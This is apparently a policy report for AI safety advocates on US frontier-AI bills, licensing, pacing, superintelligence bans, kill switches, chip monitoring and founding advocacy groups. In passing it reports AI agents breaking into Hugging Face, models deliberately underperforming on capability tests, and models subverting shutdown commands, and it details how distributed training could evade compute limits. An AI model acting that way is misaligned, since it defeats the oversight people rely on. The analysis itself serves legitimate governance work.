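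At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal procurement rules it means enough information to form a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the developer would be appealing to the department that had just ruled against it. No court could review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

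A final order requires a written finding that gives facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results. The order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The developer can apply for its removal and must get an answer within 14 days. It can also sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge would ask whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful, and would not decide independently whether Larch was dangerous.

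The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any hearing request. If the decision comes after day 45, the provisional order will have expired, and the Secretary can issue neither a final order nor another provisional order on the same facts. A missed deadline could therefore let the developer put a dangerous model back into use. Allowing a judge to grant a short extension would prevent this without letting officials keep a company under a provisional order indefinitely.

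*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the act as a bill about visibility with "a big stick attached". Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation that lasted all 45 days of the provisional order. A company that only just qualifies as very large spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the fine would be heavy for it, but a much richer company might be willing to pay. The criminal penalty may be a better deterrent, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

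The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is loose. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Read literally, a "present" risk is any such risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A Secretary who wanted to intervene early could exploit that wording, and a company could challenge it in court. Requiring a credible prospect of serious harm within a stated period would make the power clearer.

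Under the same part of the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. A developer could sue if one tried. This rule might have prevented the June controls on Anthropic, but only if the government imposed them because of such a risk. An administration could still cite another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

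The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems, and would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems so that they could carry out such an order. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, according to Broadband Breakfast.

No reported change in the November revision of the FRONTIER Act affects the time limits or fines for emergency orders, but the full text is not out yet, and campaigners should check the July figures against it when it is.

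### The case against licensing

The most common political attack on licensing is that it protects the companies that already lead the market. David Sacks called Amodei's November outline for legislation "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Large companies can spread the cost of an application over more sales, help to write standards that suit their own methods, and hire the officials who enforce those standards.

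Sacks is right that this can happen, but the size of the advantage depends on who needs a licence. The fee for a full FDA application for a new medicine is more than $4 million, and a small company can have it waived for its first application. A fee of that size would be 0.4 per cent of the $1 billion that a developer must spend before the FRONTIER Act treats it as large. A long wait would harm a young company that is running out of money more than the fee would, which is another reason for firm deadlines. Anthropic's October bill, which Hashim criticised as too weak, also casts some doubt on Sacks's charge.

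Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and 346 people died in two crashes. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating this work to manufacturers but kept aircraft certification itself. Blumenthal and Hawley's conflict-of-interest rules for staff were a sensible precaution, and they would matter more if private assessors had a say in approvals.

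A more practical objection is that officials don't know enough to judge frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement will be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The FDA partly avoids this problem with drugs because it doesn't run most trials itself. Applicants must produce the evidence, and officials review it. Since 1992, companies have also paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and approvals have become much faster. But the FDA can check whether patients got better, while there is no agreed test for whether a model will escape its developer's control. Early approvals would have to use narrower standards, such as how well the model is protected from theft and how it performs on specific tests of weapons-related capabilities.

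Opponents can also point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took more than three years to review the company NuScale's design for a small nuclear reactor. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time. A frontier model also changes far more often than a reactor. Aviation regulation handles changes better, because the FAA approves an aircraft's basic design and then concentrates later reviews on significant modifications. An AI regulator could do the same, with a full review for a new model and a much shorter one when a developer adds a risky ability.

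Licensing also gives politicians a way to punish enemies, and the events of 2026 make that fear credible. The best reply is that the government has already used such a power without a statute, so refusing to pass one wouldn't remove that power. Public criteria and written reasons would make abuse easier to prove. However, the FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, and lets the Secretary overrule the act's own expert official. An independent commission would be safer but still open to political pressure, as Trump showed when he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

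Free speech may be the strongest legal objection to licensing AI. US courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they publish, and a developer could argue that a model's code or its answers deserve the same protection. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code in the case before it, but later withdrew the ruling. Schruers, of the computer industry association, warned in March that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast.

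Supporters reply that a licence, like aircraft rules, would regulate what a model can do and not the opinions it expresses. This argument is more convincing for a system that can operate a computer than for a published file of weights. If judges treated a release as speech, the burden of proof could decide the case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a film censor had to prove its case and get a quick decision from a court. An approval system that made developers prove safety and had no deadline would fare badly under that rule. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government, but delaying court involvement for up to 45 days could still be a problem. Drafters can reduce the risk by limiting the standard to specific physical and cyber dangers and forbidding officials to consider a model's political views.

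The last objection is that strict rules would drive research abroad. A licence can apply to anyone who sells in the country, so an AI company could not avoid it by moving its laboratory overseas, just as foreign drug companies need FDA approval to sell to Americans. After the 1962 reform, some medicines reached patients in Europe years before Americans, but as reviews got faster, the US became the first country to approve most new ones. Controlling market access gives a government much less influence over a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away or keeps a dangerous model for its own use. A US approval requirement would not stop either practice, and a long American delay could help that laboratory catch up.

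## Limits on the pace of development, bans, and checks on chips

Requiring approval before release does not cover internal use, and by late 2026 laboratories were using their newest models to help build the next ones. Some campaigners therefore want the law to restrict development itself, either by slowing it or by banning the most powerful systems. Officials would then have to detect training while it is under way, which is much harder than noticing a product launch.

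### Slowing development down

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear, in one country or worldwide. The word caught on after 28 July, when employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence.

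*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the open letter from AI lab employees asks the US government to back international work on tools that could slow development if that ever became necessary. The letter would not forbid anything. The blogger thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it was not a call to slow down now. Campaigners who cite the signatures in support of an immediate pause overstate what people signed.

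The competitive pressure Schiff described makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) discusses. OpenAI nevertheless paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Sam Altman later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic had warned in *When AI builds itself* that the full version of this process might make humans more likely to lose control.

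Under the plan, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. The wait would not apply to safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The agency would also set capability thresholds, and officials could block the training or use of a model that passed a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computation, but has not suggested values for them.

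Because the wait forbids only one kind of use of one model, officials would need a test for "much more capable" and a way to tell safety work from other work. But a model that finds mistakes in training code helps with both kinds of work. Outsiders would also have almost no way to see a breach. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work is exempt. An evaluator inside the company could check logs showing which model each research agent ran on, if the law made the company keep them. But according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have not yet given their evaluators all the access they promised.

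Even with perfect compliance, a waiting period might not achieve much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in his September essay of gaining "an extra year or two". The exact figures don't deserve much trust, but the reason for the small effect is convincing. While the newest model is held back, researchers carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. A tighter rule could limit how much computing power a company devotes to automated research, whichever model it uses.

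Hashim and colleagues reported that the SAFE AI Act draft would let the government require human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its effect would depend on the limits that officials later wrote. They would first have to choose a scale, because capability has no natural unit and a limit of "20 per cent a year" means nothing without a fixed set of tests. Developers normally want high scores, but a growth limit would give them a reason to want low ones, so the tests would also have to work on models that deliberately underperform. Limits on inputs such as computation are cruder but harder to cheat in this way.

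### Pausing development and banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop the most advanced AI work instead of slowing it. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A ban on all modification could stop a company from repairing a security flaw in a model that people already use, so the sponsors should make sure the text allows such repairs.

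The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. A president could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

The permanent ban is harder to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies it to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Amodei's November essay describes AI as already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", so a prosecutor could argue that the summary's wording covers products on sale today. The Standard's account of the House bill suggests a higher threshold, that a system must surpass humans across most fields, so campaigners would do better to quote the bill than the summary.

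Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, even if it falls short of humans in other ways. Testers cannot safely check for that ability directly. The vagueness matters more than usual because recklessly breaking some of the rules could lead to up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids.

The bill is more workable where it names particular dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, because testers can look for these. In a statement carried by Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said that the bill would also halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". It could therefore outlaw development that Amodei's waiting period would only delay.

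The department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous one, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation to operate, along with related assets and intellectual property. Under the heaviest penalty, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", the government would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. These penalties are far stronger deterrents than a fine, but they don't help officials find a developer that trains in secret.

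Several AI company employees back the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions were still in committee in December and will lapse when the new Congress opens in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them and will have a chance to settle the definition.

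### Keeping the ability to shut a model down

The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies build models of any strength, provided they could still stop them. WLRN notes that one way might be to cut off users' access. A faulty switch could go unnoticed until an emergency, but regular drills would solve this. An inspector could choose a system, order the company to stop it, and time how long it took to shut down every copy.

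A shutdown drill would need to cover the company's backup sites and any copies running on rented computers. No switch would work on stolen or published weights, so a shutdown duty does not replace good security. Customers also need warning before a shutdown. If a hospital relies on a model, an order restricting only the model's dangerous functions might do less harm than turning it off.

### Watching the chips

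Officials can't see an algorithm, but training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory they use. A government could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory and track them to their owners.

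The simplest check is a register of large computing clusters. Biden's 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. The strictest international proposal would require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100s. A low threshold covers many more owners, including some universities and small firms, but leaves much less computing power unregistered.

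Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could check each large customer's identity, owners and stated purpose, much as banks do. They could also add up each customer's chip-hours and alert officials as the total approaches a legal limit, without seeing the customer's code. Ansari considers identity checks feasible in the near term. Their main weakness is that a customer can divide the work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to pool their records.

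Software can also help identify what rented chips are being used for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

Owners could move chips after registering them, so some researchers want a way to verify each chip's location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. thezvi reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. A more ambitious idea is to build a meter into each chip to count its operations. According to Ansari, developing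 the meters would take between 18 months and four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years.

Power records and satellite images can reveal undeclared sites. Data centres draw a lot of electricity at a steady rate, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm, so an unusual electricity bill would be a reason to send inspectors but wouldn't prove that an illegal training run had taken place.

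### Eight proposals for international agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight international proposals that combine these checks and divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at known sites, keeping new chips from reaching unknown sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Only two would cap chip production.

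Only four of the proposals set thresholds. Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues designed a "pause button" for computing. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban starts at | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
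|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP of training, or 10^23 of later training | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No separate threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |

The strictest proposed ban would start at a thousandth of the computation allowed by the loosest. The limits on operations per second restrict the size of a cluster, regardless of how long it runs. Miotti and colleagues' ban would apply at about 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed, and Aguirre's at about 100,000.

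Finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Nobody knows whether any of these are in secret clusters. If an agreement required every new chip to be tracked, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when a country joined. That is a good reason to start tracking before there is a treaty.

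### How low a limit can go

The time that a training run takes depends on the number of chips and their speed:

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but 4 × 10^14 is more realistic during training. At that rate, sixteen of them would perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 96 days on 30,000 chips.

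| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | Almost none |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
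| 30,000 | 30 MW | 1 day | 10 days | 96 days | A larger version of the same plant |

Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That figure rests on one analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

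A cluster just too small for satellites to spot could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is therefore close to the lowest that satellites could enforce against a developer willing to take a year. To exceed 10^25 FLOP in that time, a developer would need only about 800 chips, whose cooling equipment would look normal on an office building. Enforcing a limit below 10^26 FLOP has to rely on chip records, cloud companies and informants.

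The chip register that Scher and colleagues propose would do more to enforce their ban than their monitoring rule. A developer using a single unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need five years to reach the banned level of computation, but less than three weeks to pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

Any fixed limit will also become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 96 days to train on 30,000 chips would take the same time on about 3,300 chips in two years, and satellites would probably miss a cluster that small. If an agreement slowed algorithmic progress to 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, the same reduction would take more than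 five years. A workable law might begin with a ban whose threshold is high enough for satellites to check, but start registering much smaller clusters immediately, so that the register is ready when satellites are no longer enough.

### Splitting a training run between many sites

The calculation so far assumes that a developer keeps its chips together. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a developer that splits them among many sites, each below the 16-H100 threshold and connected by ordinary broadband. Each site, or small group of sites, trains its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them and continue training. This needs thousands of times less bandwidth than training in a normal data centre.

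In the simulation, a developer could pass 10^24 FLOP within about two years using two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Passing 10^25 took 34 sites and $31 million, and 10^26 took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Rahman concludes that developers could evade every existing or proposed compute threshold.

That conclusion is much more worrying for low limits than for high ones, because splitting the work wastes computation. Rahman estimates the loss in two steps:

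equivalent computation = operations performed × efficiency × quality adjustment

Efficiency falls when copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The quality adjustment accounts for the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. In the 10^25 case, efficiency is 0.37, so the chips must perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match 10^25 in one data centre. The quality adjustment then reduces the equivalent computation to about 6.4 × 10^24. In the $3.8 billion case, the developer breaks the 10^26 limit, but the model is only as good as one from a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the limit.

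The larger figures are also extrapolations. The largest real training run of this type that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than the largest simulated one. But the methods are improving, and a determined government might accept the waste.

Rahman recommends limiting each unregistered site's memory as well as its speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, so they can hold a bigger model without crossing the proposed threshold. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would raise the cost of the 10^25 FLOP training run by roughly half. The developer would also need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model. Monitoring internet traffic would help much less, because the data is encrypted and a site could disguise its modest traffic as ordinary use.

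More sites mean more staff who might talk. Rahman suggests rewarding informants, as the US financial regulator does, paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer such rewards for reporting chip smuggling, and Congress could extend it to illegal training. Rewards would do little against a secret government programme abroad, so treaties also need inspections at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites in this way under the New START treaty.

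### Foreign rivals, lost benefits and unused chips

Opponents of a slowdown most often argue that China would carry on and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, so a US slowdown would give them less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

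This reply works only for a short slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably an agreement with China. The two countries have little cooperation to build on. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting incidents, but this is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

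Others doubt that even American companies would slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of it, because Elon Musk would never agree. Musk publicly supported Amodei's call in September, WLRN reports. But his support doesn't bind him to slow down until a law requires it, so the prediction has not yet been properly tested.

Delay would harm people by postponing medical advances. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a limit can reply that existing models would remain available for research. That is a better defence of a waiting period than of the Sanders-Casar pause, which would also stop scientists fine-tuning a covered model for medical work. An exemption for specialised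 uses would reduce this harm, but the department would need to check that nobody used it to improve a model's general abilities.

A pause might also end in a sudden jump in the size of training runs. If factories kept making chips during the pause, developers could resume training with far larger clusters. At the growth rate Ansari estimated, the first run after a two-year pause could be 16 times bigger than the last one before it. Capping chip production would prevent this, and it would be practical to enforce because there are so few factories. A cap would also hurt people who use chips for harmless work, so a gentler option is to raise the training limit in small steps when the pause ends. Some of the build-up of chips might never happen, because investors would order fewer if they expected a long pause.

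### Why some advocates want more than a speed limit

People who want stronger rules have also criticised Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, said that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. AI Futures Project researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argued that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They also argued that official approval could lend credibility to companies that carry on much as before. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver has to stop rather than just slow down.

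These critics are right that a 60-day wait is short, but a pause depends even more on unproven checks, because a company that secretly trains through a long pause could get years ahead of its competitors, while one that breaks a waiting period gains a few weeks. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

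Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but only its feasibility depends on whether rivals would comply. The blogger thezvi has asked Amodei whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. If Amodei thinks it would, better inspections and chip records could bring him closer to the supporters of a pause. Otherwise, they still disagree about whether companies can build superintelligence safely.

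## Setting up and funding an advocacy organisation

Most people who lobby for these measures work for small non-profits, and a new group may have only a year or two of funding in which to show results. Its founder has to decide which government to lobby, what to ask for, what legal form to take, whom to hire and where to raise money. The lobbying plans need to come before the legal form, because a group that intends to spend most of its time lobbying Congress can't be an ordinary US charity.

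### Choosing a government and a measure

For a founder without contacts in Washington, a large state is probably a better place to start than Congress. State bills often move faster, and a small group can spend years lobbying Congress without seeing a vote. The Secure AI Project, which concentrates on state bills, co-sponsored S.B. 53 in California, where outside groups can formally co-sponsor legislation, and worked with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act. A federal law, however, would bind every developer in the United States and be much harder to cancel than Biden's reporting rule was.

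The measure should be modest enough for a legislator to introduce before the group's money runs out. A group that wants licensing could draft a licensing bill and meanwhile press for something smaller, such as the whistleblower section that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped in July. The founder should also decide early which amendments would make the group withdraw its support. A group that has never discussed this may split over a concession such as the removal of outside evaluation from S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act.

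### Legal forms in the United States

Most US groups set themselves up as either a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code or a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). Political committees, which fall under section 527, exist mainly to influence elections.

| Form | Are gifts tax-deductible? | Lobbying | Work for or against candidates | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | Limited | Forbidden | Large donors go to the tax authority but generally stay private |
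| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Allowed if it is not the main activity | Generally private, even from the tax authority |
| Political committee, 527 | No | Limited | Its main purpose | Public |

A chart from the IRS, the US tax authority, shows which gifts donors can deduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* states that a 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit. The service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* explains that political committees face limits on the size and source of gifts. Committees that spend independently of candidates, however, can accept gifts of any size.

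Some organisations pair a charity with a separate lobbying body, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. The two need separate accounts so that tax-deductible gifts don't pay for unlimited lobbying. Private foundations, which hold much of the money for AI safety, are more restricted than other charities. According to FindLaw, they owe tax on any money they spend on lobbying, so they can't earmark a grant for it, but they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

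### How much a charity can spend on lobbying

By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS has never set a figure for this, according to Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026). A charity can replace the vague test with a fixed limit by filing the one-page Form 5768, known as the 501(h) election. For a charity that spends $1.5 million a year, the calculation is:

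20% of the first $500,000 + 15% of the next $500,000 + 10% of the last $500,000 = $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 = $225,000

The table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same result. According to Political Law Briefing, at most 25 per cent of the limit, or $56,250, can go on grassroots lobbying. A charity that spent that much would have $168,750 left for direct lobbying.

If the charity spent $265,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the $40,000 above its limit, or $10,000. It would lose its exemption only if its average lobbying spending over four years exceeded 150 per cent of either limit, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025). If its budget stayed the same each year, those thresholds would be $337,500 a year in total or $84,375 on grassroots work. A charity that doesn't file the form risks more, because it owes 5 per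 cent of that year's lobbying spending if it loses its exemption for excessive lobbying, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5 per cent.

The fixed limit suits small charities better than large ones because it stops rising at $1 million. A charity with a budget of $50 million a year could spend only 2 per cent of it on lobbying.

Much of what advocates do doesn't count as lobbying under the IRS definitions, which cover a message only if it takes a view on specific legislation. If a public advertisement does that, printing a senator's phone number is enough to make it grassroots lobbying. Research can recommend a position without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Technical advice is also exempt if a committee has asked for it in writing, so a charity that gets the request by phone should ask for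 a letter.

### Registering as a lobbyist

Disclosure laws define lobbying differently from tax law. Urging the Commerce Department to write a strict regulation uses none of a charity's 501(h) allowance, but it can count as lobbying under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act. Lobbying on a state bill does use the allowance, but it doesn't count as lobbying under the federal Act.

| Place | Threshold | Does it cover a group's own staff? | What the group must disclose about money |
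|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than $16,000 of lobbying expenses a quarter, or $3,500 of income per client for a lobbying firm | Yes | Its lobbying spending or income, every quarter |
| European Union | None | Yes | For a non-commercial group, its budget, main sources of funding and largest donors |
| United Kingdom | Registration for value added tax (VAT), compulsory above £90,000 of turnover | No | The names of its clients, every quarter |

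A US group has to register only if it also employs a lobbyist. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time on lobbying over any three months. The group then has 45 days to register. If a policy director earns $120,000 a year and spends 30 per cent of their time lobbying, the lobbying share of their salary is $9,000 a quarter, so a group with no other large lobbying costs would be exempt. Enforcement is slow. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that prosecutors received 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports from 2015 to 2024, about 63 per cent of which were still awaiting action at the end of that period.

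The EU Transparency Register is voluntary in theory, but lobbyists must join it before they can meet a European commissioner or speak at a parliamentary committee's public hearing. Its *Guidelines* say that even a group with one person lobbying for a tenth of their time should register. The register also covers research, open letters and grassroots campaigns that aim to influence EU policy. A non-commercial group must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of its budget, so a donor could give €90,000 to a group with a budget of €1 million and stay anonymous.

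The British register covers only consultant lobbyists. *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (2025) sets out three tests: the lobbyist communicates personally with a minister or very senior official, does so for a paying client, and is registered for VAT. A charity that meets all three has to register, but not if its own director is just lobbying the technology secretary on the charity's behalf, even every week. Messages to a minister's special adviser don't count, whoever sends them.

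The UK's ethics watchdog heard that this register captures 4 to 6 per cent of lobbying. It recommended covering all lobbying and raising the maximum fine tenfold to £75,000, as Wingate reported in *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*. A private member's bill to cover in-house lobbyists, including those at charities and think tanks, had already reached the Lords. The government had declined to support it before the watchdog reported, according to Nation.Cymru's *Proposed law would shine ‘sunlight’ on UK Government lobbying*. British groups should probably start recording their contacts with government now.

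### Staff, money and signs of trouble

A budget of $1.5 million might pay for eight people in Washington, at $187,500 each including rent, travel and events. Lobbying costs include a share of overheads, so a charity of that size could afford only 1.2 full-time lobbyists within its $225,000 lobbying limit. A group that needs three full-time lobbyists would be better set up as a 501(c)(4).

Ideally, the first policy hire has already worked on legislation and earned the trust of legislative staff. Such people are scarce. Most AI safety advocates in 2025 had at least ten years' experience, and newcomers had more than ten fellowships open to them in research but none in advocacy. A small group also needs technical expertise, though a part-time adviser may be enough at first.

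Founders should agree in advance what would make them change course. The number of meetings is a weak measure, because an office can keep agreeing to meetings for years without acting. A year in which no legislator asks for the group's draft or accepts an edit is more worrying. Other bad signs are senior staff leaving over strategy and having less than six months' money while one donor decides.

### The Center for AI Policy

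The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025. It talked openly about catastrophic risk and wanted a law strong enough to reduce it substantially. Its model bill would have required licences for the most dangerous systems, with evaluations by independent auditors, secure hardware, changes to liability law and emergency powers for the government. CAIP knew the bill was ambitious, so it also published smaller requests each year. In 2025 these were whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and government planning for frontier models, and CAIP drafted a bill for each.

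CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff, or about four a week. They also ran eight briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers, and a demonstration day where AI safety teams showed officials and legislators, including Representative Bill Foster, some of the risks of AI. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, including edits that widened a safety office's powers and protected safety officials' financial independence. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI chief executives in a letter that echoed the wording of CAIP's candidate survey.

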